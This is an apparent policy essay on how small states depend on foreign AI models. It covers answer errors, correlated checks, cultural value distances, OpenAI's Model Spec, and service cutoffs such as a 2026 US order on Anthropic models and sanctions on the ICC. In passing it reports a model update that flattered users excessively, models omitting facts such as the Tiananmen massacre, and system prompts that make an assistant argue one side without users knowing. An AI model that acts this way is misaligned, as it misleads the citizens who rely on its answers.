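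The errors may have less effect on what people believe than these audits suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute studied British participants during an election and concluded that fears about chatbots and politics may be somewhat exaggerated. But its participants used chatbots directly, and people may be less suspicious of the same answer on a government website.

### Trusting what one cannot check

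Relying on someone else for knowledge is often reasonable. The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic case for this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that if A has good reasons to think that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even if A has never seen B's evidence and couldn't understand it. He discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. They could not have produced it if each had insisted on checking everything personally.

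A ministry needs good reasons to think a model is reliable on a subject, but it doesn't have to understand how the model arrives at an answer. With a human expert, these reasons come from her qualifications, her record and colleagues who would object if she were wrong. It is debatable whether a model has reasons for its answers, but people rely on thermometers, which have none, because somebody has tested them. A ministry can test a model too, provided the test questions resemble the ones officials will ask it, since a high score on American law exams is little evidence that a model is reliable on Maltese planning law.

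Asking a model why it listed a source is a poor way to find out. When Re:Baltica asked ChatGPT why it had listed Kremlin-linked pages, it replied that the search tool sometimes shows pages that aren't used for the content. This may be true, but the journalists had no way to check it.

People also tend to trust automated advice more than they should. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. An official who checks hundreds of mostly correct drafts is in a similar position, although the study tested students rather than civil servants.

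*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to its links. BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The assistants do little to discourage this trust, declining to answer only 0.5% of questions in the EBU study. More people could now be misled, since the share who use chatbots for news has risen from 7% in 2025 to 10%, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026).

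An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the checking matters. Suppose a ministry's model drafts 100,000 answers a year, 3% of them are wrong, and staff catch 80% of the errors:

100,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.80) = 600 wrong answers that stand

If the answers went straight to the public unchecked, all 3,000 errors would remain. A more accurate model may not reduce the number of errors that reach the public if staff trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose the ministry upgrades to a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, but staff catch just 40% of its errors. The number left is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.60, which is again 600. A ministry could test for this by adding known errors to the drafts and counting how many its staff catch.

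### When the check shares the error

A ministry might add a second check, which is most useful if it is independent of the first. In another invented example, each of two checks misses 3% of 10,000 wrong answers. If the checks are independent, together they miss 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, so nine wrong answers would get through. But if both checks use the same model, they may miss exactly the same errors, and up to 3%, or 300 answers, would get through.

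Most real cases lie in between. If *m* is the share that each check misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent checks, 1 for identical ones), then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

With *m* at 3% and *ρ* at 0.5, the two checks together miss about 1.5% of errors. That is half of what one check misses alone, but about 17 times what a ministry would expect if it assumed the checks were independent.

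Using a different supplier for the second check reduces the overlap in errors but probably doesn't remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The EBU's broadcasters saw this on a small scale when ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all wrongly named Francis as pope. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* likewise found that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same prompts.

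Errors from a shared model matter more in a small state, where a few institutions do most of the checking. A municipality might use a model to explain a tax rule, a newspaper might use it to check the municipality, and a citizen might use it to decide whether to appeal. If the model is wrong about the rule, all three would appear to confirm one another. Ten clerks working without the model would also make mistakes, but probably different ones, so people who compared their answers would notice.

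A single correction can fix a shared error everywhere. If an assistant keeps giving last year's filing deadline because of an old page, the tax office can replace the page and correct the answer for everyone who asks afterwards. But the office first has to find the error, which requires a check against different evidence, such as having an official read the statute.

### Is this any different from a foreign textbook?

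Small states have long relied on foreign knowledge. Their universities teach from foreign textbooks, their ministries hire foreign consultants, and their tax offices run on foreign software. None of these is free of error, and a textbook written for a large country may also describe the wrong legal system. A language model can be seen as the latest of these imports, and a very useful one. An office of three people can't employ a specialist in maritime insurance, but it can get a decent briefing on the subject from a model in a morning.

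This objection is largely right about background knowledge. It would be silly to hold a model to a standard that no consultant meets, and the alternative to an imperfect briefing is often no briefing. Hardwig's argument applies especially to small ministries, because they have so few experts of their own.

The objection is weaker for official information, partly because a model's answers vary, whereas everyone who opens the same edition of a textbook reads the same page. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Gemini's answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported a false claim in 17% of cases, though the figure for the other three chatbots was only 3–4%. The same office could therefore give two citizens different rules in answer to the same question. A ministry can reduce this variation through the model's settings, as New Zealand's GovGPT team did, but the answers may still be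 wrong, and people who word the same question differently may still get different answers.

Answers can also change without notice. In April 2025 the Nordic fact-checkers asked ChatGPT in Danish why a child had walked from Finland to Russia, and the answer agreed with Finnish reporting. When they repeated the question in May, the answer was closer to the Russian version and mentioned the boy's dissatisfaction with life in Finland. A ministry can reduce these changes by paying for a fixed version of a model, but the web pages that the software fetches will still change.

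A chatbot's answer on a government portal carries the state's authority, which is the most important difference between it and a consultant's advice to a ministry. An official normally reads the consultant's advice, decides whether to accept it and answers for the decision. No official reviews the chatbot's answer before a citizen reads it. She may reasonably treat it as the government's position, and miss a deadline if it is wrong.

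Ministries are well placed to catch errors about rules they wrote. They are much worse at checking a briefing on foreign insurance markets, where they can learn the most from a model. It makes sense to let officials explore unfamiliar subjects with a model and check anything important before acting on it. Answers to the public should meet a stricter standard and come from approved text wherever possible.

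When someone receives a wrong answer, the ministry also needs to be able to find out what it told them. GovGPT stored no questions, so if the café owner in that example had hired someone because of a wrong answer, the agency might have had no record of it, and she would have had to prove what answer she had received from the government's assistant.

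## Whose values do the models' answers reflect?

Any text a language model drafts reflects choices such as how much historical background to give for each side in a war, or whether a leaflet about divorce should sound regretful. A ministry can't check these choices as definitively as it can check a filing deadline against the statute. In survey tests, models' answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries more than anyone else's, although the tests are less precise than the reported figures suggest.

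### Where the values come from

Suppose an official in Singapore asks a model for a leaflet about caring for elderly parents. People outside Singapore wrote nearly all of the model's pretraining text, and that text affects which ideas come up first. If the raters in fine-tuning prefer advice that puts the reader's own wellbeing first, the model will give more of it. The developer also trains the model on written rules, and its content policy limits what customers may do with the service. The ministry's own instruction comes last, after training has shaped how the model tends to answer.

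Outsiders can't easily tell how much each stage of training contributes. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's models with surveys of people's values and found that GPT-3.5-turbo was further from the average country than the older GPT-3. They suspect this was caused by the raters whose preferences OpenAI used to train the newer model. But the training text may also have changed, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained later models.

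Asking a model questions in a country's language doesn't reliably make its answers reflect that country's values either. Tao and colleagues cite evidence of this from 14 countries and languages. An app that answers only in Estonian, like the one for Estonia's pupils, could still give advice that many Estonians would find foreign.

### What OpenAI lets a ministry change

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each of its rules one of five levels of authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes the levels in the version of 29 October 2026. For a ministry that builds on the API, they work like this:

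| Level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any instruction in a conversation | Cooperating with authorised people who correct the model or shut it down |
| System | OpenAI | Settings for a particular product or for the user's age |
| Developer | The ministry | The ministry's own system prompt |
| User | The ministry or the user, by asking explicitly | Approaching questions objectively |
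| Guideline | The ministry or the user, even without asking, if the context is clear | Discussing sensitive topics instead of avoiding them (2025 version) |

The rule about objectivity matters most for official information. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a developer or user can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one. Under the version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model generally answers a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should clearly state that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI therefore has to decide which questions to treat like euthanasia and which to treat like slavery, and countries disagree about that.

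A ministry that uses a model through the API has a lot of freedom to decide how it answers. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model does so, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could use the same method to make its portal argue for a pension reform. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but a one-sided answer isn't necessarily deceptive.

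Governments can change less in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. These promises should cover Malta's free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Estonia's position is less clear because its pupils use ChatGPT Edu, and the 2025 rules encourage but don't require organisations that administer ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the stricter principles.

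OpenAI also has red lines that apply to every deployment, including those it arranges with governments. It prohibits anyone from using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to manipulate people or erode civic participation. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in October.

Mowshowitz was less happy that OpenAI deleted most of its "style guidance", including a section that told the model to love humanity. He objects that loving humanity is not a style. The deletion may not affect a tax leaflet, but it shows that the company decides what counts as a value and what counts as taste. The company also revises its decisions often. The October text was the eighth version since May 2024, about one every four months.

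OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions very broadly. That is a good reason to leave most of the choices to customers, but it doesn't make the remaining rules neutral, and most ministries will probably never change the defaults. Changing supplier also changes the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September, so Maltese residents who choose Copilot may get an assistant that follows different rules.

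### Measuring the distance from a country

A common way to measure a mismatch is to ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with people's. Researchers often place both on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. People in countries further to the right care more about self-expression, which includes tolerance and personal wellbeing, and less about economic and physical security. Countries higher up are more secular and less traditional. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each country's position comes from ten indicators in the World Values Survey, including trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and whether people think abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.

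The researchers ask the model the same questions and tell it to answer as an average human being. They put the answers on a common scale and combine them into two numbers, PC1 and PC2, which capture as much as possible of the variation between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, then convert these into a position on the map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

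y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

The mismatch is the straight-line distance between the model at (x₁, y₁) and the country at (x₂, y₂):

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Nguyen and Ahmad place GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39). Take an invented small state at (1.00, −1.00), which is fairly traditional:

GPT-4o: d = √(2.66² + 1.18²) = √8.47 ≈ 2.91

Claude Sonnet 4.6: d = √(0.28² + 1.39²) = √2.01 ≈ 1.42

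Claude is about half as far from this country as GPT-4o is. GPT-4o differs from the country mostly by being too far towards self-expression, while Claude differs almost entirely by being too secular. A ministry should look at both coordinates, because it can't tell from *d* alone whether to expect more trouble with a leaflet about personal freedom or one about religious holidays.

Tao and colleagues measured these distances for five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Small states were among both the closest and the most distant. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 0.21 from Andorra's, but 4.00 from Libya's. GPT-4's answers were 4.17 from Moldova's.

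The researchers then told each model to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of the countries. But of the five places where the instruction increased the distance most, four were small states:

| | GPT-4o's distance without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
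| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Jordan, for comparison | 4.10 | 0.36 |

Telling GPT-4o that it was a Luxembourger made its answers much less like those of real Luxembourgers. Perhaps the model exaggerates what it has read about the national character, though the study doesn't establish this. For Jordan, which has slightly more than ten million people, the same kind of instruction almost completely corrected the mismatch between the model's answers and Jordanians' own. A ministry that wants to use such an instruction should therefore test it first.

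Many governments can't run this test. A map of 107 countries and territories leaves out at least 86 of the UN's 193 members. A small island state would probably have to pay for its own survey before it could measure how far a model's answers are from its people's values.

### How far to trust the map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test in 2026 with twelve models, including some from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expressive half, so the general Western lean held up well.

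The models' exact positions could shift with the tone of the instruction. Tao's team had varied the wording of its instruction but kept the tone neutral. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the tone friendly or combative, Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

Two versions of a model can also be far apart. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, is at (6.05, −1.72), which is 3.05 from GPT-4o by the formula above. A ministry that switched to the smaller model to save money could change the values reflected in the answers it receives more than it would by changing supplier.

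To find out which answers mean anything, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

σ_seed is how much a model's answer varies when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much it varies when they reword the prompt, and σ_culture is how much the models differ from one another. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the difference the researchers want to measure. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better overall, but when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

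Tao's small distances therefore can't show whether GPT-4o suits Finland better than Luxembourg. A distance of 4 from Libya is probably too large to be noise, although a current model might do better or worse than GPT-4o.

The results also complicate the usual explanation that Western training text produces Western answers. The Chinese Qwen models, which were trained on a lot of Chinese text, are also in the self-expressive half. AceGPT, the model for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. When the researchers filled in a neutral answer as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. But the researchers asked every question in English, which may have made these models' answers more Western.

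Even a reliable survey score might not predict what a model writes. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with how they behave, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. A model answering the survey picks a number from 1 to 10, while a ministry might use it to draft two pages about parental leave.

Andorra shows the limits of the score. GPT-4o was very close to Andorrans on the map, where secular attitudes go with accepting abortion. Yet abortion was illegal in Andorra in all circumstances when Tao's team tested the model. An Andorran official who relied on the score could have published a leaflet that contradicted the law. A ministry would learn more by having the model draft some of the ministry's real documents and asking local readers which passages sound wrong.

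### How models judge political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested models in a way closer to ordinary use. They asked each model to describe thousands of political figures, without asking for an opinion, and then to rate how favourably each description presented the person. Ratings of the same people differed between models from different parts of the world, broadly in line with the politics of those places. A single model's ratings also varied with the language used.

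The ratings depend on how the models interpret their own descriptions, so small differences deserve some caution. But the basic finding is plausible, and schools should take it seriously because pupils often ask who somebody was. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so El Salvador's choice of Grok over another American chatbot for its schools is political as well as technical.

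The Chinese state directly imposes limits on Chinese models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 prompts on topics sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo wrote the prompts to provoke refusals, so the model would refuse far fewer ordinary questions. Newer Chinese models may behave differently.

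A refusal is easier to notice than an omission. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives two examples of bad answers to a question about Tiananmen Square. In one, the model declines to discuss it. In the other, the model describes a historic square with famous monuments and leaves out the 1989 massacre. A pupil who had never heard of the massacre would have no reason to think the second answer was incomplete.

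These limits are narrower than the phrase "Chinese values" suggests. The Qwen models' survey answers were not especially Chinese, and a Chinese model may explain parking permits in Fiji well. The risk is much greater in a foreign ministry. Palau recognises Taiwan, so a briefing that called Taiwan a province of China would contradict the government's policy. Small states did not choose the limits on American models either, but OpenAI publishes its rules and promises to mark anything it removes from ChatGPT to comply with a law.

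### A lesson, a leaflet and a border

A New Zealand teacher might ask a model for a lesson on the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs give up sovereignty. In the Māori text, which most of them signed, they give up *kāwanatanga*, or governance, and keep *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. But the proportion depends on whose acceptance counts. If the model bases it on all the English-language writing it has processed, it may reduce the Māori reading to a paragraph near the end.

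Every sentence in such a lesson could be true, so a fact-check wouldn't catch the problem. The teacher can fix it fairly easily by giving the model the curriculum and both texts, but only if she knows there is a problem. She is more likely to know this about the Treaty than about a subject she has never taught.

In Singapore, parents aged 60 or over who can't support themselves can apply for a legal order that makes their children pay maintenance. In the leaflet about elderly parents, a model might explain this correctly and then add that supporting one's parents is a personal decision and nobody should feel guilty about setting boundaries. In an official Singaporean leaflet, that advice undercuts the law being explained, because an adult child might reasonably conclude that the duty is optional. Many readers elsewhere would find the same advice kind and sensible.

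The ministry could instruct the model to state legal duties first and give no advice about family relationships. This would probably work better than telling it to answer like a Singaporean, because an official can check whether a draft follows those two rules.

The right answer to a question about territory depends on who is asking and why. GPT-4 described Dokdo as disputed, which helped to start South Korea's push for its own models. The description was accurate in the sense that Japan does claim the islands, but the South Korean government objects to the word "disputed" because it denies that there is a dispute to settle. Yew and colleagues mention that answers to politically charged questions also motivated Taiwan's push for its own models.

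Guyana, which has fewer than a million people, faces a similar problem on a larger scale. Venezuela claims nearly all of the Essequibo region, which Guyana governs and which makes up about two-thirds of Guyana's territory. A mother who asks a Guyanese government portal where to register a birth in Essequibo needs the address of an office, with no remarks about sovereignty. The ministry can and should instruct the model through the API to answer this way. But a pupil who asks why Venezuela claims the region needs an honest account of Venezuela's arguments, and so does a Guyanese diplomat who has to answer them. Applying the registry's instruction to all three would leave Guyana's diplomats less prepared.

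### Who should choose the values?

A government might decide to set the model's values itself, but no country has a single set of values. Lu and colleagues count control over a model's values among the advantages of pretraining from scratch, and note that a state can also add local norms to an open model through further training.

A model's distance from the national average can hide differences among a country's people. Suppose half of them are at (−1, 0) on the map and the other half at (3, 0). The average is (1, 0), so a model at that point looks perfectly matched, with a distance of zero, but it is two units away from every citizen. Real populations don't divide this neatly, but Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and in Singapore Muslim couples divorce through a separate religious court. A divorce leaflet based on a single national setting would get both the law and the tone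 wrong for some readers.

A government that can set a model's values can also use it for propaganda. China has done this through regulation. A small state could do it without training a model, by adding a sentence to a system prompt that tells a school's assistant to present the ruling party's record favourably. This is harder to detect than the false pages that Russian websites publish for chatbots to find, because the answer comes from the pupil's own government and needn't contain a false statement.

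Foreign control of a model gives citizens some protection against their own government. OpenAI's red lines apply to its government customers, so a ministry that used the company's models to manipulate voters would risk losing its account. A government that runs its own model faces no such limit. But relying heavily on the supplier would be unwise. OpenAI lets developers choose a model's viewpoint without telling users. It would also have to notice the abuse before it could act, and it may be reluctant to cut off a government because it wants governments as customers.

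Domestic safeguards seem more dependable. Callaghan Innovation let anyone who asked read GovGPT's system prompt, and every public body could publish its prompts and a record of changes to them. An opposition party, a teachers' union or a newspaper could then see when a ministry told its assistant what to say about a reform. For schools, the body that sets the curriculum is better placed than a minister to write the instruction, because it already has to defend its decisions about history in public. A government with its own model would also need to publish the example answers and rules it used in fine-tuning, because it could train a preference into the weights that doesn't appear in the prompt.

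## Can a foreign government or supplier cut off or change the service?

Yes. In June 2026 the US government ordered an American company to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The order was not aimed at small states, and the models came back within three weeks. Suppliers also routinely retire, alter and reprice their models, which can disrupt a ministry too.

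### The order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most powerful public model. Three days later, it received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood the concern to be that people could get around Fable's safeguards against misuse.

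When the US ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two of its top models, the company disabled both for all customers, including Americans. Its other models kept working. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that blocking only foreigners was impractical because customers of every nationality share the same cloud service. By several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

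Anthropic complied but objected. It said that a government should be able to block an unsafe model through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard. The company had a commercial interest in objecting, but its customers also couldn't see what the government was worried about or how long the ban would last.

The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of approved American organisations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Aktan's *US lifts export controls on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* cites a letter in which the government said that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. But Axios' *Trump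 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that it was unclear what the company had changed. A ministry abroad therefore can't learn much from this case about predicting the next order.

After weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later because of the directive. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would regain access. If a bloc of about 450 million people can lose access that quickly, a small state negotiating alone can hardly expect better terms. The G7 countries also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. No G7 country is a small state, although the EU, which takes part in the G7, has several as members.

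Public services in small states probably did not depend much on Fable 5. It had been out for three days, too short a time to build and test a government portal. The school programmes in Estonia and Malta use other companies' models, Luxembourg's civil servants have a Mistral chatbot, and Iceland's trial of Claude was due to end in April. A portal that ran on an older Claude model would have kept working. Individual officials who had started using Fable 5 would have had to finish their work with something else.

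The same order would do more damage if it covered a model that ministries had used for a year. In the same month, at the US government's request, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers. A ministry that had lost Fable 5 probably could not have switched to GPT-5.6.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes war crimes and genocide. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. Like a small state, the court relies on American software for almost everything it does.

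In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred Americans and American companies from providing him with services. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that a breach can bring up to twenty years in prison or a fine of $1 million. That May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

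Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, went further, telling a committee of the British parliament that cutting Khan off was the court's decision (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised and asked the committee to correct an inaccuracy in this evidence (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*), but it maintains that the court controls its own users' access. It remains unclear who switched off the account.

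Who made the decision may matter less than Microsoft suggests. Even if the court did, it acted because an American supplier could not lawfully go on serving the prosecutor. If a minister came under American sanctions, his ministry could face the same choice between disconnecting him from its email and AI tools and risking the loss of those tools for all its staff.

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, said the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's office but not stopped its investigations. He expected that sanctions on the whole court, by contrast, would bring it to a halt.

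The US government announced those wider sanctions on 9 October 2026. Quell (2026) reports in *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that American businesses have six months to end their ties with the court. The sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027. Van den Berg (2026) writes in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that the court's member states met in late November to discuss how to delay or soften them.

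Software may be an exception. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) reports that a US Treasury licence issued on the same day lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it attributes the story to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. If the report is right, the court can keep its software, but only while the US Treasury leaves the licence in place.

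Customers had very different amounts of time to prepare in these cases. The court got 180 days. *General License No. 12* (2026) from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, allowed 30 days to wind down existing business involving people the United States had sanctioned in August. Anthropic's customers had no warning.

### Inspection, retirement and quiet changes

A foreign government may be more interested in reading a ministry's text than in cutting off its service. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, authorities with a warrant or similar order can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. This could include a ministry's stored chatbot questions, answers and uploaded files. American investigators use this power in criminal cases. It is hard to know whether they have used it on a small state's government, because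 a court can forbid the provider from telling its customer.

A provider can hand over only the data it has kept, and it may change how much it keeps. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data from the model for 30 days, so that it could detect attempts to defeat the safeguards. The New Zealand agency behind GovGPT chose not to store people's questions. If GovGPT had used Fable 5, the agency could not have promised that the supplier wouldn't store them.

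Suppliers regularly retire old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. API customers kept access to GPT-4o throughout. A ministry therefore has reason to build on an API, where suppliers usually announce retirement dates in advance, rather than on a consumer subscription. When a model is retired, the ministry still has to test a new one and often rewrite its instructions.

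A supplier can also change a model without renaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. A less obvious change, such as a model becoming slightly more likely to tell people that they qualify for a benefit, might go unnoticed for months. A ministry can avoid such changes by paying for a fixed version, but it then has to accept that version's retirement date.

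Suppliers have raised prices too. In early 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised their price. That March, the chair of the British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee exchanged letters with Microsoft about the increases (*Correspondence between Chair and Microsoft, in relation to Microsoft 365 price increases*, 2025). A supplier could also impose a steep rise on a government that has already trained its teachers on a product. This is still only a possibility, though Malta will soon find out what a second year of subscriptions costs.

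Terms of use can exclude a customer or a whole country. As of 2025, OpenAI did not offer its services in Belarus, which has about nine million people. Suppliers also refuse particular uses. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for certain purposes, and the Department of War responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. A supplier could also refuse a small state's interior ministry, which might be good or bad depending on what the ministry wanted to do.

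A supplier may also pull out for its own reasons. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, report that OpenAI shelved a large data centre project in Britain on its own initiative and has begun to distance itself from another in Norway. They describe no political pressure in either case, and suggest that OpenAI may have been trying to show financial discipline before selling shares to the public.

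### Is a language model a chokepoint?

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

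One example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Those banks could not simply choose another system, because the banks they wanted to pay weren't on it.

The panopticon effect, in which a state gathers intelligence from network hubs under its jurisdiction, applies fairly well to foreign-hosted models. Officials type drafts, plans and citizens' details into them, and all this text passes through the supplier's machines. If the supplier is American, the CLOUD Act gives the American government legal authority to demand data the supplier keeps. A few companies handle text from governments around the world, which makes them attractive sources of intelligence.

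The chokepoint effect applies less well to AI models, because a ministry can change its model without anyone else having to do the same. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could turn to older Claude models, Google's models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The loss was an inconvenience for most of them, whereas an Iranian bank lost much of its foreign business.

Open weights weaken the effect further. No government can recall a file that a ministry has already downloaded, and nobody abroad can read the text that the ministry processes with it on its own machines. Axios adds that Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models that rival Claude Opus 4.8, and an American order to an American company doesn't reach those. (A ministry that uses them still depends on their makers for the next version.)

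Farrell and Newman's account fits better if the hub is the United States rather than any one company. Within a single month, the US government restricted the newest models of two competing companies. It also has authority over some of the hardware. Kazakhstan, which is not a small state, waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia's chips. So the United States can block or delay other countries' access to the newest models much more easily than it can leave them with no model at all.

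Milward told the British committee that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that there is little sense in cutting off an ally that pays for it. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. Milward is probably right that commercial interests make a deliberate attack on a friendly country's services unlikely. But countries can lose access without any American hostility towards them, as they did under the June order, which arose from a dispute between Washington and a company in California.

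Frequent use of this power also gives others a reason to escape it, as Farrell and Newman warned. The ICC began backing up its evidence because it feared losing access to Microsoft's services. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company.

### What a "sovereign" offer protects

American companies have responded to these worries with products they call sovereign. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concluded that the products usually rearrange a country's dependence on the companies without ending it. The researchers' institute has received money from all of these companies except OpenAI, and one of them is a consultant to Google. The institute disclosed these ties, and the conclusion is unfavorable to the donors.

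| Arrangement | What it helps against | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting in the country | Breaches of rules on where data must stay | The supplier's control of the model; American orders to the supplier |
| Local staff | Access to the data by employees abroad | Orders to the parent company |
| Keys held by the customer | Reading of stored files without the customer's consent | Text that the model is processing; loss of the model |
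| A cloud run by a local company | Most direct foreign demands for data | Need for the foreign company's updates and technology |
| A disconnected copy | Remote shutdown and remote reading | Updates, repairs and replacement chips |

With customer-held keys, a ministry encrypts its stored files and keeps the key outside the supplier's cloud, so the supplier can't read the files and has nothing useful to hand over. But an ordinary language model can't work on encrypted text, so the software has to decrypt a file before the model can summarise it, and during that time the text is readable on the supplier's machines. Some suppliers add confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip while a program is using it. This reduces the exposure, but the ministry has to trust the supplier's design. If the supplier withdraws the model, the ministry can still open its files with its key but has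 no model to process them with.

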